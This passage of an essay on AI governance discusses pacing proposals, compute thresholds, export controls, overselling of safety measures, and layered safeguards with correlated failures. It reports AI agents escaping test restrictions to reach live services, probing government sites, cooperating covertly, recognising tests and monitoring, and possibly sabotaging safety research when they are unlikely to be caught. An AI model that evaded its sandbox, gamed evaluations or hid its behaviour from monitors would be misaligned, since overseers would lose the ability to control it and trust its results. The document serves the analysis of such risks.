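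The definition of superintelligence could cause disputes because descriptions of it differ. The sponsors' announcement describes AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. A summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* includes systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Developers could argue that the first definition applies only to future systems, but the second might cover some models already on the market, and the new department would then have to supervise their destruction.

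### What the labs held back

The labs did hold some work back. In the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company's largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller ones had resumed. Besides the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own framework. Brockman later said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

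In September, OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 14 September, Altman had explained that OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run would be safe, before each major round of reinforcement learning. Six days later, an agent that was supposed to see only stored web pages reached a live public chatbot service. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that this was impossible. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that the company ended the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. It also decided not to resume training the model involved.

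The September case supports both sides of the argument about pacing. OpenAI stopped valuable work although no law required it to, and writing down its assumptions had probably made the failure easier to recognise. But it had approved the run based on a flawed argument, and extra time for writing safety cases helps only if someone can spot the errors in them.

Without a comparable incident, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect model weights and improve alignment. It says it will wait longer if the work isn't good enough by then. Smaller research projects continue. According to Mynavi News, the company has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

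Anthropic is also trying out a shorter version of its proposed waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that this wait could get longer. Work on safety and security is exempt, but what counts as such work is open to interpretation, since training a model not to cheat, for instance, may also make it better at its tasks.

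Neither company stopped selling new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It has since paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and Sol by late November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. When OpenAI cited its September halt in its reply to Amodei, it was unclear whether the halt had ended.

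Google also kept releasing models, with four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that opposes Amodei's plan. Releases alone don't reveal how fast a lab is training its next model, so this doesn't prove that Google ignored the call Hassabis had endorsed. It does show why a company that holds back might worry about losing ground to rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs were following similar standards.

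### Whether China would catch up

In December 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, examined the usual objection to slowing down, which is that China would carry on at the same speed and take the lead. It concluded that slowing down is more compatible with an American lead than many people think. It estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow American work.

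The larger figure builds on an estimate by the think tank IFP. The top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and IFP calculates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The formula used above for export controls also gives 13 months, since ln 16 / ln 12.6 is about 1.09 years. IFP then estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months by training on the outputs of American models. ChinaTalk thinks they gain somewhat more in other ways, such as buying training data a few months later at a much lower price.

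If so, American delays would slow Chinese labs as well. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months to test it, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk points out that this would not strictly be pacing, since the American labs would keep building at full speed.

Limits on the compute that American labs use would reduce their lead more. Halving it would cut their compute advantage from 16-fold to eightfold, and the lead from compute alone from 13 months to about 10. If Chinese labs still recovered 6.5 months, the actual lead would shrink from about six and a half months to a little over three. If American labs used only a quarter of their compute, the lead would disappear. It would shrink less if Chinese labs gained less from following as the gap narrowed. ChinaTalk expects such limits to reduce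 the lead but probably not eliminate it, which seems right for moderate cuts and too optimistic for deep ones.

The estimate of what Chinese labs gain by copying rests on little evidence and may soon be out of date. Anthropic says, based on early evidence, that hiding its models' full reasoning has cut the data copiers collect by 90–99%. But copiers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. ChinaTalk believes that Chinese labs have followed American ones most closely in coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

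Amodei's waiting period would not produce the benefit that ChinaTalk expects from delayed releases, because it restricts a lab's own use of a new model but not its sale. If the lab sold the model during the wait, Chinese developers could start learning from it while the lab could not use it for capabilities research. Delaying the release as well would prevent this, but the lab would lose sales.

Amodei's September essay describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, with a speed limit on AI self-improvement in between. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that nobody can check the speed limit from outside. Amodei takes as his model arms treaties that limited missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but they can't show what a data centre is doing. Evaluators inside the labs could find out, but China and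 the United States would each have to let them in.

The article also draws on a mathematical model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, when the leader is willing to pause and the follower would use the pause to catch up, the follower changes its behaviour if it comes to see catastrophe as worse, but not if its supply of chips is cut. On this view, sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing would do more for an agreement than tighter export controls. Amodei wants both, and has praised the White House's steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China.

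### Critics who see self-interest

Many critics think Anthropic is promoting itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) drew attention to the timing of the June report, which came days after the company reportedly filed confidentially to go public. The scientist Gary Marcus said Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, accused the company of asking the government to save people from Anthropic itself, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

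The most detailed criticism of this kind is Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, written after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. It points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date for pre-training, that Anthropic decides for itself when the safety work is good enough, and that the company had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in its October share prospectus. The article accepts that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the dates, which would answer part of the objection.

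Self-interest doesn't fully explain the companies' actions. OpenAI supported pacing while ruling out a share sale in 2026, and Altman gave safety concerns as the reason. Both companies also gave up time they could have used to get ahead of each other. But a company can have both commercial motives and sincere worries, and outsiders can't judge how much it lost by delaying without knowing what it would otherwise have done.

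A related fear is that regulation would protect the companies it was supposed to control. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that newcomers would be shut out by rules that only companies with large legal teams can meet. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who would have the power to stop AI systems. The concern about newcomers is weaker for a law that covers only companies at or near the frontier, because most start-ups would be exempt. The concern about officials applies to any agency that could halt training, and a right to challenge its decisions in court would only partly address it.

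### Critics who want a full stop

Other critics take the danger as seriously as Amodei does but think his remedy would barely reduce it. Sanders compares AI development to a car racing towards a cliff and says the driver should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, similarly describes a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait.

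Häggström supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level. Six of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would add up to only 12 weeks, while six of the proposed law's 60- to 90-day waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are upper limits, because some of each wait would overlap with work the lab had to do anyway. Anthropic's voluntary measure is therefore far too short to achieve its stated purpose, though the legal version might be just long enough.

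Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but rejects the strategy behind it. Amodei believes that a leading company can draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that this also draws them into a race to superintelligence, which the safety gains don't justify if even the best company's standards are inadequate.

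Some employees of AI labs support the Sanders–Casar bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. Sanders's office said that the companies had taken no meaningful steps to slow down, overlooking OpenAI's halt that summer. But every delay so far has been temporary, and the company that imposed it decided when it would end.

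The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors had urged Democrats to make it a priority if they won the November elections. Democrats won both houses, with control starting in January 2027, but Trump can veto anything they pass. A narrower law may have a better chance. Before the election, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up the AI oversight bills already before Congress, citing the escapes of AI agents from test environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

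## Why single measures get oversold

People who manage fisheries, forests and pastures also tend to expect too much of a single solution. In *Going beyond panaceas*, Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies (2007) define a panacea as one type of governance, such as private ownership or government control, applied to every environmental problem. They argue that uncertainty tempts people to rely on a few simple models and to assume that most users of a resource want the same things. Ostrom compared this to doctors once prescribing two aspirin for every illness (ASU News, *Articles detail why conservation efforts often fail*).

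In *Moving beyond panaceas in fisheries governance*, Young, Webster and colleagues (2018) examine tradable fishing quotas. A regulator sets the total catch and divides it into shares that fishers can buy and sell. Supporters expected this to protect fish stocks and make fishing more efficient, and the policy spread quickly after the 1980s. In some countries fish stocks kept declining, and in others a few owners ended up with much of the quota. Young and colleagues blame simple stories about how fisheries work, the political power of people who profit from quotas, and mental shortcuts such as generalising from a few early successes.

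Both papers concentrate on failures, so they can explain how people come to oversell a policy but not how often they do. At least seven explanations might apply to AI safety measures. The two that best fit the five levers both involve mistaken assumptions about how other people will behave.

### Assuming that everyone will comply

A safety measure looks strongest when people imagine every company and country following it. If a safeguard halves the risk from each lab that adopts it, total risk falls by 50% when every lab does, but by only 10% when the adopters account for a fifth of the risk. The most careful labs are often the most willing to adopt a safeguard, so the real reduction may be much smaller than people imagined.

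The pause letter required all key actors to take part, and none did. Amodei thought "effective and well-enforced" export controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, but Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad until November 2026. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause, but it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A defender of the company argued in a comment on Karnofsky's February 2026 post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the plan had always depended on regulation.

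This explanation fits the pause, the companies' promises and export controls well. It fits compute thresholds less well, because companies above them have a legal duty to comply. It fits interpretability least, since a lab can examine its own models without anyone else's cooperation.

Assuming that nobody will cooperate can be just as misleading. In the ecologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons", herders ruin a shared pasture because each of them gains by adding more animals. *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, 2007) shows that this prediction depends on five assumptions, including that the pasture has no rules and that the herders decide independently. In laboratory experiments, people overused a shared resource when they decided anonymously, but came close to the best level of use when they could talk face to face between rounds.

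These results make it seem less certain that careless rivals would race ahead if Anthropic stopped, as the company has forecast. Companies competing for billions of dollars have less reason to cooperate than volunteers in a laboratory, but there are few of them and their leaders can talk to one another.

### Assuming that nobody will adapt

People also overestimate a measure when they assume companies will keep behaving as they do today. Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit successive export limits. Chinese companies that could not import the best chips rented them. Labs improved their models through reinforcement learning, which pre-training compute hardly reflects. Nvidia was responding to the rules, while the labs mainly wanted better models, but in both cases the measure became somewhat less effective.

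A company can adapt even to a rule it wrote itself. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its original policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a danger threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. The company therefore had an incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably, which is hard for outsiders to detect.

Proponents often foresaw such changes but underestimated their speed. Heim and Koessler, for example, expected compute to become a worse guide to risk only gradually. By autumn 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* already addressed the objection that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 might make training compute a worse guide to capability. It suggested that regulators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model.

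Strong evidence supports this explanation for export controls, compute thresholds and company policies. For interpretability, adaptation is still mostly a worry about future models, which might learn to hide the signals detectors rely on. Nobody has tried a pause, so the prediction that labs would stockpile chips and ideas during one is untested.

### Preferring what is easy to measure

Lawmakers need rules that companies can follow and courts can apply, which favours numerical measures. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that an easily measured quantity lets companies know whether a law covers them, but that tests of a model's abilities are better at identifying risky models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that AI laws rely on compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance. Transformer adds that testing every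 new model for dangerous abilities would be too expensive for many start-ups, and that regulators can't count a model's users until after its release.

Numbers can also make a research result look more conclusive than it is. In an interview for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Nanda about a probe that he understood to detect "harmful intentions in an AI" 99.9% of the time. Nanda replied that this was technically true but that people would probably be "a lot more impressed than they should be". The probe came from DeepMind's jailbreak test, so it detected harmful requests, not harmful intentions in the model. People had also had little chance to try to defeat it.

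This preference explains very well why lawmakers chose compute. It doesn't explain the voluntary commitments of 2023, whose wording was so vague that researchers often disagreed about whether a company had kept them. Nor does it explain overselling, since people can choose a measurable quantity without overselling it. Heim and Koessler, for example, knew that compute was a crude measure and therefore recommended it only for a limited role.

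### From "necessary" to "sufficient"

Many arguments for a measure start by showing that the alternatives are inadequate. A deceptive model can fake its answers, for example, so people concluded that they would have to look inside it. But showing that one method fails doesn't make another one work. If two methods each have an independent 20% chance of becoming reliable, the failure of one leaves the other at 20%. Only someone who assumes that at least one of them must work can conclude that the other will.

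Nanda told Wiblin that he no longer expects interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and that he doesn't expect anything else to either. He compared such a guarantee to one that a particular person will never betray you.

Young and colleagues describe a similar error in fisheries. In Alaska and elsewhere, people overstated the risk that a fishery would collapse without tradable quotas, so quotas looked like the only way to prevent collapse and other policies got little attention.

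People can make the same mistake about export controls. Amodei wrote that if the United States and China reached powerful AI at the same time, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown "essentially impossible". If he is right, a lead is necessary for slowing down but not sufficient, because someone also has to decide to use the lead for that purpose.

It is hard to find anyone who claimed in print that a measure was sufficient, not just necessary. Amodei didn't, and Nanda had to correct his own essay after overstating what Amodei had claimed about interpretability. The White House commitments don't fit the explanation, because the White House called them only a first step in the official text. Readers probably do much of the exaggerating themselves, but Nanda's overstatement is the only clear example among the five cases.

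### Losing the caveats

Research on health news provides the best measurements of how claims become exaggerated as they spread. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) draws on 462 press releases on health-related studies that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the original journal papers and 668 news stories about the studies.

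The researchers compared the strength of each claim with what the paper said. They rated claims about causes on a seven-point scale. For example, a statement that drinking wine is "associated with" higher cancer rates scored low, while a statement that wine increases the risk of cancer received the top score. A press release counted as exaggerated if it claimed a cause when the study had found only a correlation. The team also looked for advice that was more direct than the paper's, and for conclusions about people that went beyond what the paper had inferred from studies of animals, cells or simulations.

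| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Of the 261 news stories about correlations in the sample, 92 followed an exaggerated press release. Based on the percentages in the table, about 75 of those 92 exaggerated the cause, compared with about 30 of the other 169. Roughly 70% of the exaggerated stories therefore followed an exaggerated release. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) notes that scientists approve these releases. Journalists therefore deserve less of the blame than they usually get.

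The study doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since an exciting result might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently. The figures may also be too low, because the researchers used the journal papers as their standard and some of those probably contained exaggeration too. Encouragingly, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that press releases later made fewer overstatements about causes.

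Caveats can also disappear before a policy reaches lawmakers. Young and colleagues write that fisheries economists tend to acknowledge the limits of their models in scholarly work but often omit or play down those limits when recommending policies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seems to have lost a caveat in a similar way. Karnofsky, who supported the 2026 changes, wrote in his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post that he had always seen the original as a first version, to be revised with experience. He was frustrated that people had treated it as Anthropic "binding oneself to the mast". A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said in almost every conversation on the subject that the policy was an explicit commitment people should hold the company to.

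The commenter's account is one person's recollection, but people were also more likely to read the policy as a commitment because it required a pause. If the recollection is accurate, the company's staff dropped the qualification before any journalist or campaigner could.

### How the compute threshold grew

Compute thresholds are a good test of whether caveats disappear, because specialists wrote their caveats down. In an April 2024 article, Lennart Heim wrote that a threshold should trigger closer examination of a model, "rather than being the sole basis" for deciding which rules apply. He also called thresholds "currently one of the best metrics available".

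The praise grew stronger over the next six months. By August, Heim and Koessler were calling training compute the "most suitable metric", though they italicized "only" when limiting thresholds to use as an initial filter. In the autumn, Transformer described thresholds as "uniquely suited" to catching certain dangers before they arise, but also wrote that they were "not a silver bullet" and should not alone determine whether a company may release a model.

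Later specialist work repeated the caveats. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which Heim co-wrote in November 2024, recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". The 2025 paper on legal loopholes also describes compute as an imperfect way to identify dangerous systems. That year, the European Commission's research service published an outside study of thresholds, with Heim among its authors, so officials could hear directly from a leading proponent.

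Politicians and campaigners changed the claim more, by attaching greater consequences to the number. Biden's order, which came before Heim's article, required reports above its threshold. The EU set a threshold ten times lower and imposed heavier duties above it.

Heim and Koessler advised the reverse, arguing that a crude measure should trigger only mild requirements and that stricter ones should have a higher threshold. They still considered the EU law mostly consistent with their approach, because a company can show that its model is harmless and later guidance can match the safeguards to test results. But they acknowledged that the duties to reduce risks and secure models might appear to go beyond what a filter should trigger.

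PauseAI's proposed treaty attached the strictest consequence to the number. It would use the EU's figure to ban training unless safety could be guaranteed, rather than to trigger tests. PauseAI wasn't misquoting Heim, because it wanted to stop development, not choose models for inspection.

A critic of compute thresholds omitted the caveat most completely. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's "actual risks regardless of these factors". Heim and Koessler had recommended using both, with compute to select models and tests to judge them. Newsom's question made sense as an objection to SB 1047, which imposed heavy duties on the basis of compute and cost, but it misdescribed what the main academic proponents of compute thresholds wanted.

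Lost caveats only partly explain the reputation of compute thresholds. Specialists kept repeating that compute was a crude guide, but some people who used thresholds based more decisions on them anyway.

### The need for one clear demand

A campaign needs a demand that people can quickly understand and agree to sign. The 2023 letter's call for a six-month pause was short enough for a headline, but its longer plan for audits, regulators and liability rules was not, and many people judged the whole proposal by the pause.

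The 2025 statement against superintelligence followed the same pattern. Some of its politically varied signatories might not have signed a more detailed version, though nobody tested one.

Campaigners' need for a simple demand can explain how they presented the pause and the later call for a ban, but not why the other measures were oversold. Interpretability and compute thresholds began with specialists who weren't collecting signatures, and the White House commitments were a list of eight promises. The need for a simple demand also can't explain why experts writing for other experts sometimes promise too much.

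### Money, careers and commercial advantage

Most of the prominent advocates had something to gain. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers will pay for explanations of a model's decisions. Karnofsky spent much of 2023 helping to get companies to adopt responsible scaling policies. He disclosed in *We're not ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

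Careers can have a similar effect. Wiblin describes "enormous hype" around mechanistic interpretability, which grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Nanda thinks the field's early history biased its choice of problems. Its small founding groups wanted to understand networks completely, when many others doubted that a model's internals would reveal anything, and later researchers neglected broader approaches.

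Nanda's behaviour is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. He leads an interpretability team, but he publicly lowered his expectations for the field, and his team published unfavourable results about its own tools. Critics also have interests. Huang sells the chips that export controls restrict, and Cohere makes the smaller models that it defended against compute thresholds.

Young and colleagues have stronger evidence from fisheries, where powerful quota owners protected the value of their quotas by lobbying for catch limits above the levels scientists recommended, with a visible effect on policy. For the AI measures, the evidence shows only that people who made large claims often had a stake in them. They may have taken up the work because they already believed in it. The five cases don't allow a comparison of people who had the same evidence but different stakes, so it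 remains a conjecture that the stakes led to the large claims.

### In defence of the proponents

Proponents can reply that they hedged and that their critics attack a caricature, and the record mostly supports them. Amodei recommended interpretability research, transparency laws and export controls together, and wrote that each was a good idea in its own right. Heim and Koessler stated explicit limits on the use of thresholds. Critics who accuse such proponents of believing in a magic solution often attribute to them the views of their least careful readers.

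Hedges don't fully excuse an author, though, because emphasis also affects what readers expect. Amodei's essay includes both Anthropic's 2027 goal for interpretability and his own bet on an "MRI for AI" in five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035. The goals sound alike but aren't identical, so a reader who remembered only the 2027 date could expect success three to eight years earlier than Amodei bet.

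A bold claim can also help people act together. Suppose ten labs would each accept a pause if the other nine did. None will move until they all have the same pause in mind, and a demand with a fixed length and a named model gives them something definite to agree on. Economists call this a focal point. A careful list of ten partial measures helps less, because each lab can choose a different one.

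A simple formula can spread quickly. Eight months after Anthropic published the first company safety policy, 16 companies had promised to adopt something similar. Karnofsky now says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had known how people would react to later changes. A more modest promise might have been easier to keep, but might also have attracted less attention and put less pressure on rivals.

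A focal point has to be clear, but it doesn't have to be exaggerated. In the British study, 57% of the press releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of those without. The difference could be due to chance, and the results for the other two kinds of exaggeration were similar. Releases with a caveat about causes did slightly better, if anything, with 69% getting coverage compared with 51% of those without one. Sumner and colleagues could not compare two versions of the same release, and getting a health story into a newspaper is much easier than getting rival companies to stop work. But the results give campaigners little reason to think they will get less attention if they are honest about a measure's limits.

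Exaggeration can also make later corrections harder and more damaging. Karnofsky worries that people at AI companies will become afraid to admit mistakes or change policies that aren't working. Mowshowitz, who examined how far Anthropic had broken its promises, is concerned that outsiders may have relied on commitments the company later dropped. Both concerns are reasonable. If Anthropic had stated clearly in 2023 which parts of its policy it might abandon under competition, it could have revised them with less damage to trust, though the policy would have looked weaker from the start.

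Finally, some measures disappointed because nobody fully adopted them. The labs' refusal to pause doesn't show that a pause would have failed, but anyone who expects a measure to be widely ignored should not rely on it alone. Amodei's estimate of a one- or two-year lead was conditional on good enforcement, so weak enforcement doesn't refute it. But anyone who planned to use that lead for safety research also needed to know how likely good enforcement was.

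## Whether combining imperfect measures solves the problem

Specialists who give up on finding one decisive measure usually recommend combining several imperfect ones, so that one can catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. Nuclear operators, for example, try to run their plants reliably, but they also monitor them constantly and prepare emergency responses.

The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known image, the Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. These weaknesses can be mistakes by front-line staff, bad management decisions or flawed designs. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, a paper on the metaphor's use in medicine, explains that the holes open and close at random, and that a patient is harmed when they line up.

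Nanda recommends layering safeguards for AI and considers it the only choice, according to Wiblin. Dung and Mai report that OpenAI names defence in depth as a core principle and that Google DeepMind relies on it against misuse. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes the complaint that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

### The arithmetic of three layers

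Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous events, and a miss by one makes a miss by the others no more likely. The chance that all three miss the same event is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause that defeats all three at once. The shared cause is present in 5% of dangerous events, and nothing stops those. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall, so in the remaining 95% of events it must miss 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%. If those other misses are independent, the joint miss rate is

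0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%

If a shared cause makes all three safeguards fail in 5% of cases, their joint miss rate is about fifty times higher than the 0.1% expected if they failed independently, even though each safeguard is as good as before. Two of these safeguards would together miss about 5.3%, so the third hardly helps, and a hundred more could not bring the rate below 5%. Making the shared cause half as common would cut the joint rate almost in half.

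### Research on shared failure

Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making a model safe through training or design with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or deception that emerges early in training. Three of the methods are easy to add to existing training: rewarding a model based on human ratings, rewarding it based on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All five conditions that could make the first of these fail could also make the other two fail.

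Debate and representation engineering are a more promising pair. In debate, two models argue in front of a human judge, while representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Representation engineering might miss a model that learned early on to deceive, but debate might expose it. Debate fails if the models collude, but representation engineering doesn't. Only one of the seven conditions, that a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways, clearly threatens both.

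Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning, not experiment, and call them exploratory. They left out monitoring, safety tests and governance, which they consider promising additions because these measures work so differently.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) later measured this overlap directly in checks that can block an AI agent's action, such as deleting a database, before it happens. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 59 (10.5%) of the 560 actions that a check should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, they would have had about six misses in common. They had 29, about half of each judge's total, as in the calculation above. A third Claude judge caught only three of those 29.

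In this test, adding a list of fixed text-matching rules helped much more than adding a judge from a different company. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but the rules and one of the two judges together missed only seven actions, about as many as expected if their misses were independent. A judge from a different company offered no clear advantage over another Claude judge.

Yang detected no link between the rules' errors and the judges', but had too few cases to show that the errors were independent. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cases they were not designed for. The test also did not include anyone trying to get past the checks.

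Attackers make a large difference because they look for the places where the holes line up, while the Swiss cheese model emphasises holes lining up by chance. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on two small, older language models against attackers who knew which defence they faced. The safeguards did not fail independently, in large part because some harmful requests were easier to get answered whatever the defence. One probe of a model's internal activity separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well (AUROC 0.93) but blocked none of the attackers' prompts.

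The strongest safeguard let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another. When the researchers tested all seven safeguards together, the combination wrongly refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% they had estimated from separate tests. Adding a safeguard can therefore cause more wrongful refusals than testing it alone suggests.

AI models used to check one another may also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. If that pattern continues, models will become less useful as backups for one another even as each becomes a better judge.

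*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. It also describes a study of AI-written programs in which a majority vote among five improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

### Shared causes across the five measures

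Nobody has measured how failures overlap among the five levers, but their record suggests four shared causes.

| Measure | Competition between labs | Reliance on company disclosure | Change of government | Models that recognise tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Some effect: a lab may release a model before its tools are good enough | Strong: outsiders lack the weights | Weak | Some effect: detectors developed on obvious tests may miss ordinary deception |
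| Compute thresholds | Weak: the law binds every developer above the line | Strong: developers report their own compute | Strong for US federal rules, weaker for state and European ones | Affects the tests that a threshold triggers |
| Voluntary commitments and company policies | Strong | Strong | Some effect: pressure to comply can fade | Strong: policies act on test results |
| Export controls | Weak among American labs | Some effect: officials need exporters' records | Strong | None |
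| A pause or pacing | Strong | Strong, unless inspectors have access | Strong | Affects tests used to decide when to continue |

No single cause defeats all five measures, so they are more varied than three AI judges from one company. But one event can damage several. Within about four months of taking office after the 2024 election, the new administration revoked Biden's reporting threshold and declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule on chips. Government action can also depend on the government's own disclosure. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it.

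More efficient training is a fifth shared cause. It lets capable models stay below a compute threshold, makes a limited supply of chips go further, and makes a secret training run harder to detect during a pause. A government that relied on those three measures could see all of them weaken at once.

The most worrying shared cause of failure inside a lab is that models may recognize when they are being tested. According to Business Standard, Anthropic acknowledged that models may understand both their tests and their monitoring better than researchers believe. If so, monitoring might not catch what the tests missed. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research. They warned that their tests could miss a model that would do so only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

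Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study that compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. A model succeeded in 61% of attempts where it correctly guessed what the test measured, but in only 23% of those where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

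OpenAI recommends combining fixed tests, monitoring of models in training and real use, and AI auditors that search for faults. It argues that the combination gives stronger evidence than any one method, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). This combination is better than three sets of tests because a model in real use has no test to recognise, though it may still suspect that it is being tested. In the November study, models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and in 5–24% of cases from real use.

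A lab's tests can also all miss the same thing because nobody thought to look for it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduced the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, found that current alignment tests do not screen for most of it.

### Measures that depend on one another

In the Swiss cheese model, every slice protects the same victim from the same danger, but most of the five levers don't work that way. For example, interpretability can't slow down a Chinese lab if export controls fail to, and export controls can't make an American model honest. When only one measure addresses a danger, the others are not backups for it, so multiplying their miss rates is meaningless.

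Some of the measures depend on others. An international slowdown needs verification, because each side will want to know that the other has slowed down too. Verification may depend on records of who bought which chips and how much compute each developer used. Export controls and compute thresholds can supply some of those records.

As with Amodei's plan for export controls and interpretability, the chances of success multiply because every part has to work. If the agreement, the inspections and the records each have an independent 90% chance of working, the slowdown has a 27% chance of failing. Three independent, equally reliable backups would all fail only 0.1% of the time. Anyone who proposes a portfolio therefore needs to explain which measures can replace one another and which only work together.

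Dependence between measures can also be useful. Companies' voluntary frameworks were weak protection by themselves, but they served as a model for SB 53 and similar laws and so helped create a legal duty to publish such frameworks. However, requiring a company to publish its standard doesn't make a lenient standard stricter.

### When a portfolio excuses weak parts

Someone who defends a weak safeguard can always say that another one will catch what it misses. If the people responsible for every safeguard say this, nobody has to show that any of them works.

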